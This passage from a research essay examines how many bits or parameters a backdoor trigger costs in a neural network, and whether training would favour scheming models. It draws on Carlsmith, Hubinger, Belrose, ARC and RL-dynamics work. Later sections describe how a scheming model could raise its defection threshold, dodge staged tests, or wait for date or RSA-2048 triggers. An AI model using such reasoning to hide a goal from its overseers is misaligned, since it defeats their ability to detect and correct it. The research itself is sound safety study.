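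We can work out a small example exactly using the earlier linear classifier, with ordinary scores between 1 and 5 or between −5 and −1 and a target label of +1. We add a constant b to every score, and a further w if the trigger is present. We then draw b and w independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and calculate the probability that they give each network's behaviour on every test input.

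| Network | Without the trigger | With the trigger | Bits if no test input has the trigger | Bits if some do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | b between −1 and 1 | b + w between −1 and 1 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Conditional | b between −1 and 1 | b + w above 5 | 1.4 | 8.3 |
| Unconditional | b above 5 | b + w above 5 | 7.3 | 8.0 |

When the test includes triggered inputs, the behaviour adds 5.2 bits to the description length and the condition adds only another 0.3. When the test leaves them out, the conditional network has the same description length as the clean one, and the condition appears to shorten the description by 5.9 bits compared with always answering +1.

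The bit counts also depend on the initial distribution. With a standard deviation of 10 and triggered inputs in the test, the conditional network takes 5.3 bits and the clean one 7.3. The clean network takes more because it has to ignore the trigger, and when typical weights are large, b + w is less likely to fall near zero than above 5.

Nobody appears to have made this comparison on a real backdoored network. The main obstacle is precision. If a condition adds about 20 bits, the length of a code that names one trigger among a million strings, it would be one part in 60 million of the estimate for Pythia 31M. Freezing the original model and measuring only the volume of a small adapter could reduce the problem. The total would then be thousands or tens of thousands of bits, and the difference might be detectable.

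### Rare triggers

Real tests fall between the two columns of the table because they average the divergence over many inputs. Let p be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, and let D be the divergence between the network's answers with and without the behaviour, summed over the whole answer. For example, an answer of 25 tokens that differ by 2 nats each gives D = 50. If a change to the weights leaves the gate that detects the trigger permanently off, the average divergence rises by pD. If the change leaves the gate permanently on, it rises by (1 − p)D, assuming the same D in both directions.

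| Share of test inputs with the trigger | Gate stuck off | Gate stuck on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.005 | 49.995 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.9999 | 49.995 | 0.005 |

In the first row, removing the gate leaves the loss under the cutoff of 0.01, so the neighbourhood includes networks without the backdoor, and the ability to detect the trigger adds no bits. In the second row, removing the gate gives a loss 50 times the cutoff, so the weights that detect the trigger have to stay close to their trained values. The change from the first case to the second happens at p = 0.01/50, or one triggered input in 5,000. The last row is the opposite case, in which the conditional network is hard to distinguish from the unconditional one.

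The number of bits changes gradually above that point. Suppose that moving one of the gate's weights by a distance w raises the divergence on triggered inputs by Dw², and that the gate fails completely at w = 1. The average over all the test inputs is pDw², which stays below the cutoff while w is less than √(ε/(pD)). This limit is 0.045 for p = 0.1 and 0.45 for p = 0.001. A trigger 100 times rarer lets the weight move ten times as far, which reduces the number of bits by 3.3. If all 135 weights of the detector that Qi and colleagues built for VGG-16 acted this way, the rarer trigger would reduce the total by about 450 bits without any change to the network.

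The learning coefficient treats rare triggers differently. In theory it describes the limit as the loss tolerance shrinks to zero, where any trigger that ever occurs matters. The gate weights in this example would add 135/2 to λ whether p were 0.1 or 0.000001, and nothing if p were zero. But the practical estimator raises the loss by a definite amount, about λ log N/N, and noise that raises the loss that much can destroy a gate that matters on very few inputs. The forum post *Interpreting Complexity* makes a similar argument about memorised examples. Noise that ruins the model's answer to one input in a large dataset barely raises the average loss, so the noise first destroys the parts that serve only a few inputs.

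Measurements on real models confirm that the choice of text matters. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) reports learning coefficients for individual attention heads in a small transformer. Two heads that continue repeated patterns had almost the same coefficient on general text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on computer code.

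An experimenter therefore has to choose p, and no single choice is right. Setting p to the trigger's frequency in the training data measures how many bits the condition takes on the training distribution. Testing on half triggered and half untriggered inputs gives a higher bit count, which is closer to the number needed to specify a gate that works reliably.

### From bits to training

Under the basin volume hypothesis, training favours networks in proportion to their volume, so each extra bit makes a network half as likely. A condition that adds 20 bits would make a network about a million times less likely than an equally good one without it. Scherlis and Belrose think the hypothesis is reasonable when it compares whole regions of low loss. They think the strongest version, in which training samples exactly as Bayesian statistics prescribes, is probably false for real networks.

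EleutherAI later trained small networks with different activation functions on modular addition, addition that wraps around like hours on a clock. Volume generally fell during training. ReLU and GELU networks had similar volumes, but more of the GELU networks went on to learn the general rule. EleutherAI concluded that a single measure of complexity was unlikely to capture which solutions an architecture favours.

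Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, give the corresponding formula for an ideal Bayesian learner. After N examples, the logarithm of the odds between two solutions is approximately

N × (difference in loss) + log N × (difference in λ),

with each difference taken so that a positive value favours the first solution. Two solutions that fit equally well differ only in the second term, and the one with the lower λ wins. They tested this on transformers that judge strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly, one checking that the brackets nest and the other checking only that opening and closing brackets are equal in number. Reweighting the data to raise the λ of one rule shifted the share of models that learned each. Wang and Murfet note that it remains a hypothesis that ordinary training follows the Bayesian odds.

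The formula also links bits to poisoned examples. Suppose that a conditional policy has a λ higher by Δ than a clean policy that ignores the trigger, and that the clean policy loses D nats on each of k poisoned examples. The Bayesian learner prefers the conditional policy when

kD > Δ log N.

For Δ = 100 and D = 50, this takes 28 poisoned examples in a dataset of a million and 37 in one of 100 million. The nearly constant number of poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments is compatible with this. The comparison is loose because the formula assumes a fixed mixture of data as N grows, and here the poisoned share shrinks. If the formula holds even roughly, an experimenter can infer little about Δ from the number of poisoned examples without also knowing D.

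### Rank, weight norm and examples

Other measures are easier to obtain than bits, and each depends on different details of the experiment.

| Measure | What a matched pair must share | What else changes the result |
|---|---|---|
| Local volume | architecture, initial distribution, cutoff | test inputs, sampling error |
| Learning coefficient | architecture, loss | test inputs, noise settings |
| Smallest adapter rank that works | starting model, data | learning rate, scale of the adapter |
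| Weight norm at equal loss | starting model, adapter size | random seed |
| Fewest poisoned examples | clean data | batch size, order, training algorithm |
| Resistance to noise | amount of noise | whether the noise goes into weights or activations |

Researchers have tested adapter rank on backdoors more than any other measure. Lelle trained the RFC backdoor into Qwen 2.5 1.5B with 25 poisoned examples at three ranks. The average success rate was 52.8% at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32, while accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed between 95.4% and 96.3%. These results don't establish a minimum rank above 8, because Lelle used only one non-zero number of poisoned examples at rank 8, and Clarke and colleagues' German backdoor worked at rank 1. Lelle also appears to have kept the adapter's scale constant a fixed, so the factor a/r that multiplies the adapter's output would have fallen from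 2 to 0.5 as the rank rose from 8 to 32.

*Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) also found that rank matters. Across ranks from 4 to 512, higher ranks made adapters more vulnerable to backdoors. *When LoRA Betrays* (2026), which studies image generators, offers a reason. A low-rank update tends to change the responses to similar inputs in similar ways, but a backdoor might require the model to draw a cat when asked for "a cool car" and a car when asked for "a car", two requests that are almost identical inside the model.

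But a condition may need no extra rank. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that adding one fixed vector to a model's activations on every input was enough for a backdoor task. Presumably later layers already responded to the trigger, and the vector changed how they used that response. The conditional and unconditional policies could then each be a single vector, and comparing their ranks would show no difference.

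The weight norm measures how far an adapter has moved the model's weights, and by this measure a condition that takes a larger movement to reach the same loss would be more complex. Lelle's rank-16 poisoned adapters had norms 0.4% to 2.9% higher on average than clean ones, depending on which matrices they modified. On the larger Qwen 2.5 7B, the random seed affected the weights more than the number of poisoned examples did. Lelle trained no adapter that labelled every prompt as benign, so these norms don't show how much complexity the condition adds. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a detector that uses the norm and four related statistics and was 97% accurate on 500 adapters.

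### Tests on models with hidden behaviour

The closest uses of these methods try to detect hidden behaviour, not to measure its cost. Scherlis and Belrose had hoped local volume would eventually help find backdoors and scheming. EleutherAI tried it on POSER, a benchmark of models that researchers trained to be aligned or misaligned. In earlier work on POSER, adding random noise to the models' activations changed the misaligned models' answers more than the aligned models' answers. EleutherAI added the noise to the weights, as local volume requires, and the misaligned models changed slightly less on average. That would give them slightly larger volumes and fewer bits, but the difference was too small to separate the two groups well.

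EleutherAI also computed a local volume for each input to look for unusual inputs. The score for each method is the probability that it ranks a random unusual input above a random ordinary one, so guessing scores 0.5. Treating small volumes as suspicious averaged 0.380 over eight datasets, worse than guessing. A variant that compared patterns across noise directions scored 0.572, while a method based on the model's activations scored 0.762 over ten datasets. EleutherAI then dropped this line of research.

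These results don't show that a hidden condition takes few bits, because the POSER models were not matched pairs that differed only in a trigger, and adding random noise to every weight is a poor way to find a small gate.

*Interpreting Complexity* had more success by measuring the learning coefficient separately for each input. The experimenters fine-tuned a GPT-Neo language model on simple children's stories and a few "trojan" strings, such as a sentence about a balloon followed by a long run of random characters. They added noise to the weights and recorded how much the loss on each string rose. In the examples shown, the four trojans scored between 270 and 364, and the seven ordinary stories between 170 and 217.

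The score covers a single input, so a rare trojan is not hidden as it would be in an average over the dataset. But the trojans were whole strings that the model had memorised, so the high scores may reflect the random characters more than any trigger. An experiment closer to a backdoor would compare a model that gives the same ordinary answer to many different prompts containing a trigger with a model that gives that answer to every prompt.

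## From an implanted trigger to a goal that defects conditionally

A matched comparison of backdoored networks would measure what a deliberately trained trigger condition adds. A schemer has a goal that leads it to behave well only while it expects correction and to defect otherwise, but no attacker implants that goal. Ordinary training would have to select it over the alternatives, and one reason might be that it is simpler.

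### A wide choice of goals

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this argument in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. Suppose a model trained to collect gold coins ends up wanting as much gold as possible over all time. If it understands how training works, it can reason that doing well now will stop developers from changing its goal and may bring it more power later. The same reasoning works for paperclips, hydrogen and most other goals that reach beyond the current episode (one run of a task, for which the model receives its reward). Far fewer goals directly motivate a model to do well in training: the goal the developers intended, goals that coincide with it on the training data, and reward itself. A training process that favours simple goals therefore has many more candidates among schemers, the models that reason this way.

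Carlsmith separates this from the counting argument, which is that training may well land on such a goal because there are so many of them. In a code where a goal with an n-bit description has probability 2⁻ⁿ, a single 10-bit goal has a probability of 1 in 1,024. A group of 1,024 goals of 20 bits each has the same total probability, although each is about a thousand times less likely than the 10-bit goal. Scheming could therefore be likely because one scheming goal is short or because many longer ones exist, and measuring the shortest goal doesn't show how many longer ones there are.

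Evan Hubinger, whose earlier analysis Carlsmith discusses, measures simplicity by the length of the program needed to do what the network does, which depends on the programming language. Carlsmith prefers parameter simplicity, by which an algorithm is simpler if the network uses fewer parameters to encode it. Training could favour simpler algorithms in this sense because the parameters they free up can improve the reward on other tasks. Parameter simplicity is close to the parameter counts for hand-built backdoors.

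### How much a simpler goal could save

Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a model needs to represent a concept such as honesty. He assumes that a trillion-parameter model knows at least 10,000 concepts of this complexity and devotes at most 1% of its parameters to them, which gives at most a million parameters each. A schemer whose goal took one parameter would then save at most 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the model.

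But a schemer has to understand honesty too, if only to imitate it, so the relevant quantity is the number of parameters needed to turn a concept the model already has into its goal. Hubinger pictures the goal as a pointer, an instruction to pursue whatever lies at a certain address among the model's concepts. Carlsmith supposes that there are 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion, so 50 bits are enough to give each one its own address. At one parameter per bit, a scheming goal with a very short address saves at most about 50 parameters over a goal with an average one, or one twenty-billionth of the model. At the 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter that Tan and colleagues measured in adapters, 50 bits would take about 15 to 25 parameters.

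Whether such a saving matters depends on why training favours simplicity. If the only reason is that the model can use the freed parameters to earn more reward, saving 50 in a trillion is negligible. If the basin volume hypothesis holds, the size of the model doesn't matter, and saving 50 bits would multiply the odds of the simpler solution by about 10¹⁵. Carlsmith mentions evidence for a built-in bias towards simplicity, but judges the saving as a share of the model's capacity, which fits the reward explanation better.

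He also doubts the argument's prediction that a model trained entirely on gold coins could end up pursuing hydrogen if training selected hard for the simplest long-term goal and the path it took didn't matter. Concepts that are prominent in training may be easier to adopt as goals, but that would also favour reward and the goal the developers intended.

Guesses about which rules are simple for a network to learn can be wrong even in much easier cases. Lelle expected the adapters trained on "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" to respond to any technical authority followed by a section number, because that rule seemed more compact for a low-rank adapter than an eight-token string. But the Qwen adapters learned a narrower rule about RFCs.

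### The reasoning a schemer has to do

A model with a conditionally defecting goal also has to do extra computation each time it runs. According to Carlsmith, a schemer must see that doing well in training serves its goal, and keep checking whether it is time to defect without being fooled by situations that developers staged to catch it. If it also sabotages work in the meantime, it has to choose when to do so and keep its excuses consistent.

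Carlsmith estimates how much computation a schemer spends deciding to play along with training, for a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 sequential steps on each input. If the decision takes ten steps and the model starts its task only afterwards, the decision uses about 0.1% of the computation. Even at a generous million parameters per concept, a simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters. Carlsmith concludes that schemers probably lose more on speed than they gain on simplicity.

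The two percentages measure different resources, and nobody knows how training trades one off against the other. Carlsmith acknowledges that a network might do the scheming steps in parallel with the task and lose no time. Or it could store the conclusion "do well in training" and skip the reasoning, though the stored conclusion would take parameters of its own. Training might then keep the conclusion, because it produces good behaviour, and discard the goal that led to it.

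A model can't store in advance whether to defect now, because the answer depends on the situation. Carlsmith compares this to deciding when to steal in a heavily policed state where the police keep staging opportunities. He thinks that for models only somewhat better than people, checking could take a lot of computation. Even so, he suspects that the differences in speed and simplicity could both be outweighed by larger influences, such as how early developers stop training.

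### Programs and networks

Separating speed from simplicity makes most sense for programs, since a short program can run for a long time. In a network, the weights have to implement every step of the reasoning, so computation at run time also constrains the parameters. Hubinger accepts this. He denies that a schemer could become simpler by storing the results of its reasoning, because in every new situation it has to work out what training rewards. Similarly, a network can add any two three-digit numbers with one procedure, whereas a table of the answers would need 810,000 entries.

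In Carlsmith's simplified analysis, all the models have the same knowledge of the world and the same way of pursuing goals, and differ only in their goals. He cautions that a schemer's extra reasoning might need extra parameters. If it does, the analysis makes schemers look simpler than they are.

Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, who worked on the local-volume estimates, rejects the step from programs to networks. Hubinger's formal argument starts from a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, reading a tape of random bits. If each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a particular 10-bit program has a 1 in 1,024 chance of turning up, and a particular 20-bit program has a chance of about 1 in a million. Belrose objects that this result has a strong preference for short programs built into it, and sees no reason to expect it to hold for neural networks. She regards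 simplicity as relative to a chosen prior. She takes arguments about parameters more seriously than arguments about Turing machines, though she doesn't think they succeed either.

Hubinger replies that a formal model prevents logical mistakes even when its assumptions are wrong, and that most adjustments for real networks leave the conclusion unchanged. Belrose thinks an obviously incorrect formal model is worse than none. She prefers to rely on research into spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn smooth functions before rapidly varying ones.

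The measurements support Belrose's point that an estimate made for programs does not obviously translate to networks. Local volume and the learning coefficient can rank the same two networks differently, and the number of bits changes with the initial distribution and the test inputs. But a measure designed for networks can have some predictive value, as the learning coefficient did in Wang and Murfet's experiment with brackets.

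### Backdoors as a model of scheming

ARC's analogy between backdoors and scheming requires no assumption about which goals are simple, because it treats training as an adversary that might produce any model. The unmodified model corresponds to a robustly aligned one, which behaves as well outside training as during it.

This correspondence changes the baseline for measuring complexity to a model that always behaves well, since training would quickly correct one that misbehaved on every input. We therefore have to compare the conditional network with the clean one, and the difference in complexity includes the bad behaviour as well as the condition that triggers it. In the small linear classifier with triggered test inputs, that difference was 5.5 bits, of which the condition accounted for 0.3.

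Christiano and colleagues analyse a detection problem that formalises this correspondence, and the order of moves in it matters. The attacker first chooses the distribution of inputs and the original function, f. The trigger is then drawn at random, and only after that the attacker chooses the backdoored function, which may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.

If the attacker could choose the trigger, they would take two functions that agree almost everywhere and use an input on which they disagree, and the defender could not tell which function was the original. The attacker must also choose the original function, f, before seeing the trigger. Suppose each function in the class answers 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. An attacker who already knew the trigger could choose the f that answers 1 there, and a backdoored function that answers 1 somewhere else. The backdoored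 function on the trigger would then look like the original function on an ordinary input, because both answer 0.

The defender wins by relearning the function. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. The defender labels about 100,000 random inputs with the suspect function, uses them to predict its answer on the input in question, and repeats this many times with fresh samples. Each sample has at most a 10% chance of containing an input on which the two functions disagree. Predictions from the other, clean samples are wrong on at most 1% of random inputs on average. The majority prediction can miss a trigger only if clean samples fail on it at least 40% of the time, which is true of at most 2.5% of random inputs. The argument requires a random trigger, because an attacker who could choose the trigger would pick one of those inputs.

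ARC describes relearning as a kind of regularisation, meaning a pressure towards more ordinary functions. It removes an exception at a random input because the exception is arbitrary and nothing in training leads a new model to reproduce it. A schemer, however, decides when to defect by reasoning about its situation. ARC warns that training a new model could run into the same problems that produced the schemer, so the defender's success shows little about whether simplicity pressures would remove scheming.

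A defender with limited computing time does much worse. Under standard kinds of cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can change a circuit's answer at the trigger alone, and no polynomial-time defender can detect the change noticeably better than by guessing. The construction takes a function that contains a secret key, alters its output at one input, and scrambles its code to hide the alteration. ARC considers it unlikely that training would produce anything so precise, though trained networks are hard to read anyway. Failing to find a condition is therefore weak evidence about its size. A defender who had the secret key could find the backdoor easily, so ARC suggests studying the training data and watching the model during training.

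### Training without examples of defection

An attacker teaches a backdoor with poisoned examples, but a schemer's training data contains no rewarded examples of defection, because training corrects any defection it detects. The formula for the ideal Bayesian learner favours the conditional policy only if the clean policy's loss on poisoned examples outweighs Δ, the conditional policy's extra learning coefficient. With no poisoned examples, Δ has to be negative, meaning the conditional policy has to be simpler overall than the clean one. If Δ is 100 and there are a million training examples, the odds against the conditional policy are about e¹³⁸⁰ to 1.

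For a schemer, we can divide the difference roughly into

Δ = gate + reasoning − saving.

The gate detects when to defect, the reasoning connects good conduct in training to the long-term goal, and the saving is how much simpler that goal is than the intended one. Parts that share weights can't simply be added together. The backdoor experiments are mainly relevant to the gate and Carlsmith's pointer calculation to the saving, but nobody has measured the reasoning.

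The argument assumes that the clean policy fits the training data as well as the conditional one. If scheming earned more reward, that advantage could replace poisoned examples. Studies of backdoor persistence don't settle whether it would, because they start from a model that already has the condition. Their results are divided on whether larger models keep backdoors better. Weights that produce deceptive reasoning because they were trained on it directly may also respond to further training very differently from weights that produce it as a means to another goal.

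Reinforcement learning can produce conditional policies without planted examples, because it strengthens whatever the model happens to do before a reward. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that language models in four controlled environments learned shortcuts such as appearing safe only in situations that resembled tests. In some cases, their ordinary performance score stayed the same or improved. Presumably the environments rewarded these shortcuts, so training still favoured the conditional behaviour.

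### Why varied training might favour a general strategy

A more general route to scheming starts with reward-seeking, in which a model habitually reasons about how to get reward and acts on the answer. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, offers a formal way to measure which training pressures make such a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same compute, favours strategies that work across environments.

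An earlier toy model in the forum post *Physics of RL* illustrates how training could favour reward-seeking. On each attempt, a model either reasons about reward or works directly on the task, and with enough practice it can succeed either way. Reward-seeking can become dominant if it starts with a higher success rate or improves faster. What the model learns in one environment partly transfers to others. Reasoning about the grader may help in every environment, whereas a trick that works in only one gains little from training in the others.

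A simplified version shows the effect of variety. Let p be the probability that the model reasons about reward in a given environment, and θ the logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p). Let g be the lead in success rate that this reasoning gives, N the number of environments, and c the fraction of each update that carries over to another environment. Then θ grows at the rate

p(1 − p) × g × [1 + c(N − 1)].

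The factor p appears because training can reinforce only what the model tries. Ordinary skill eventually catches up and closes the lead, so g has a limited total over training. If that total is 10, in arbitrary units, and c is 0.1, reward-seeking takes about 100 environments to grow from 1% of attempts to half of them, or about 1,000 if it starts at 0.1%. *Physics of RL* also finds that a rarer starting pattern can win if training is varied enough, with a boundary that is nearly a straight line when rarity and variety are both on logarithmic scales. The simplified version gives each environment the same amount of training, so the total grows with N, and it doesn't show what happens with fixed compute.

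The toy model leaves out the complexity of what the model has to learn. A reader commenting on the post objects that skills take a lot of training to learn. If one general strategy replaces many local tricks, it should win because it requires less learning. If reward-seeking still needs the local skill in every environment, it adds to what the model has to learn, and training shouldn't produce it. *Physics of RL* describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including that practising a task without reward-seeking doesn't help the model do the task with reward-seeking.

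The evidence from trained models is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic documents to teach checkpoints from different stages of reinforcement learning that the grader wanted one thing and another authority, such as the users, wanted something else. It found that reinforcement learning can make a model side more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

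A reward-seeker isn't necessarily a schemer, since it may have no goal beyond a high score. But its behaviour depends on what it believes earns reward, so it could act differently when it believes it isn't being graded. Varied training may also produce separate policies instead of one general strategy. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* argues that training on several objectives in turn can produce either, depending on how easily the model can tell the environments apart and how strong the pressure to share circuitry is. Varied training therefore favours one strategy most clearly when the environments look alike or the network has little room for separate ones.

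### Recognising when to defect

Most backdoors respond to a string, which an attacker can make rare and exact. A scheming model would have to infer from scattered clues whether developers can still correct it. Models may already have some of this ability, because understanding their situation makes them more useful for many tasks. Apollo Research reported in March 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 often recognized when it was in an alignment evaluation.

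If a model already represents "this is a test", a gate that uses this representation may need few extra weights, as in the single-bit attacks on image classifiers. Training the backdoor may still take many examples. Qwen3-4B could presumably tell 2026 from 2025 before Pallakonda and colleagues trained it, yet their date-triggered backdoor took at least 750 poisoned examples. Some of those examples must have been needed to teach the behaviour rather than the trigger.

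A schemer's gate also has to avoid false alarms. Pallakonda and colleagues' best agent had a false trigger rate of 0.3%, which over 100,000 training episodes would mean 300 defections for training to correct. A schemer can lower this rate by requiring stronger evidence before it defects. Consider a detector whose output is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and averages 0 in training and 3 when developers have lost control. With a threshold of 2.75, it has a false trigger rate of 0.3% and detects 60% of real opportunities. Raising the threshold to 5.2 lowers the expected number of false alarms in 100,000 episodes to 0.01, and the detector still detects 1.4% of real opportunities.

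Moving the threshold changes one number, so extra caution needs no extra parameters. Correcting false alarms would tend to move the threshold toward more caution anyway. But developers can stage opportunities that look real, which raises the detector's output in training and makes staged and real opportunities harder to separate. Staged opportunities work like the contrastive clean examples in backdoor experiments. They may teach the model to behave well in general, or to defect under a narrower condition.

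### Dates and later events

A date trigger is closer to a schemer's condition than an arbitrary string is, because the model can relate it to what it knows about time. The rules "the year is 2026" and "the year is later than 2025" fit Pallakonda and colleagues' data equally well, but a model that learned only the exact year would stop defecting in 2027. But a date is still a few characters in the prompt, and developers can write any date into a test.

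A trigger based on events after the model's training data requires more inference. The prompt might contain a headline about an election that the model has never read about. No single string identifies such headlines, so the model has to judge whether an event is unfamiliar because it happened after the training data ends or because it was obscure. An older local news story could set off the behaviour by mistake.

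Fine-tuning on headlines about later events also teaches the model about those events, so an experimenter has to test it on other headlines to see whether it learned the general condition. If it did, the number of poisoned examples measures how hard it was to connect a judgement about time to the behaviour, but not how hard it was to learn to make that judgement, which the model may have done in pretraining.

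Developers can't fake every kind of clue. An example of Paul Christiano's that Carlsmith mentions involves RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor. A model could behave well until it saw the factors, which it could check by multiplying them. This trigger would almost never fire by mistake, but a model that hadn't already memorised the number would have to store its 2,048 bits, which would take about 600 to 1,000 parameters at the storage rates measured in adapters. It would also need a way to multiply. Carlsmith objects that a model waiting for such an obvious sign could wait too long, while its work helps people prevent a takeover.

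### The cost of the goal

Even if the gate took no extra weights, the network would still need capacity for the goal. Most of the implanted behaviours are short or fixed, such as a language, a label or a shell command. A schemer needs a goal that stays the same across many situations and enough planning ability to pursue it when the opportunity comes. General training may supply much of that planning ability, since developers want models that can carry out long tasks.

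Experiments on emergent misalignment, such as Nadaf's steering of an ordinary Qwen model, suggest that some harmful dispositions are easy to bring out. But a tendency to give bad answers isn't a long-term goal, and it gives the model no reason to behave well during training. To measure the cost of a goal like a schemer's, an experiment would have to train a model to pursue a goal over many episodes and let it work out for itself when to hide that goal. If the experimenters used poisoned examples to teach it when to hide the goal, they would be measuring a backdoor again.
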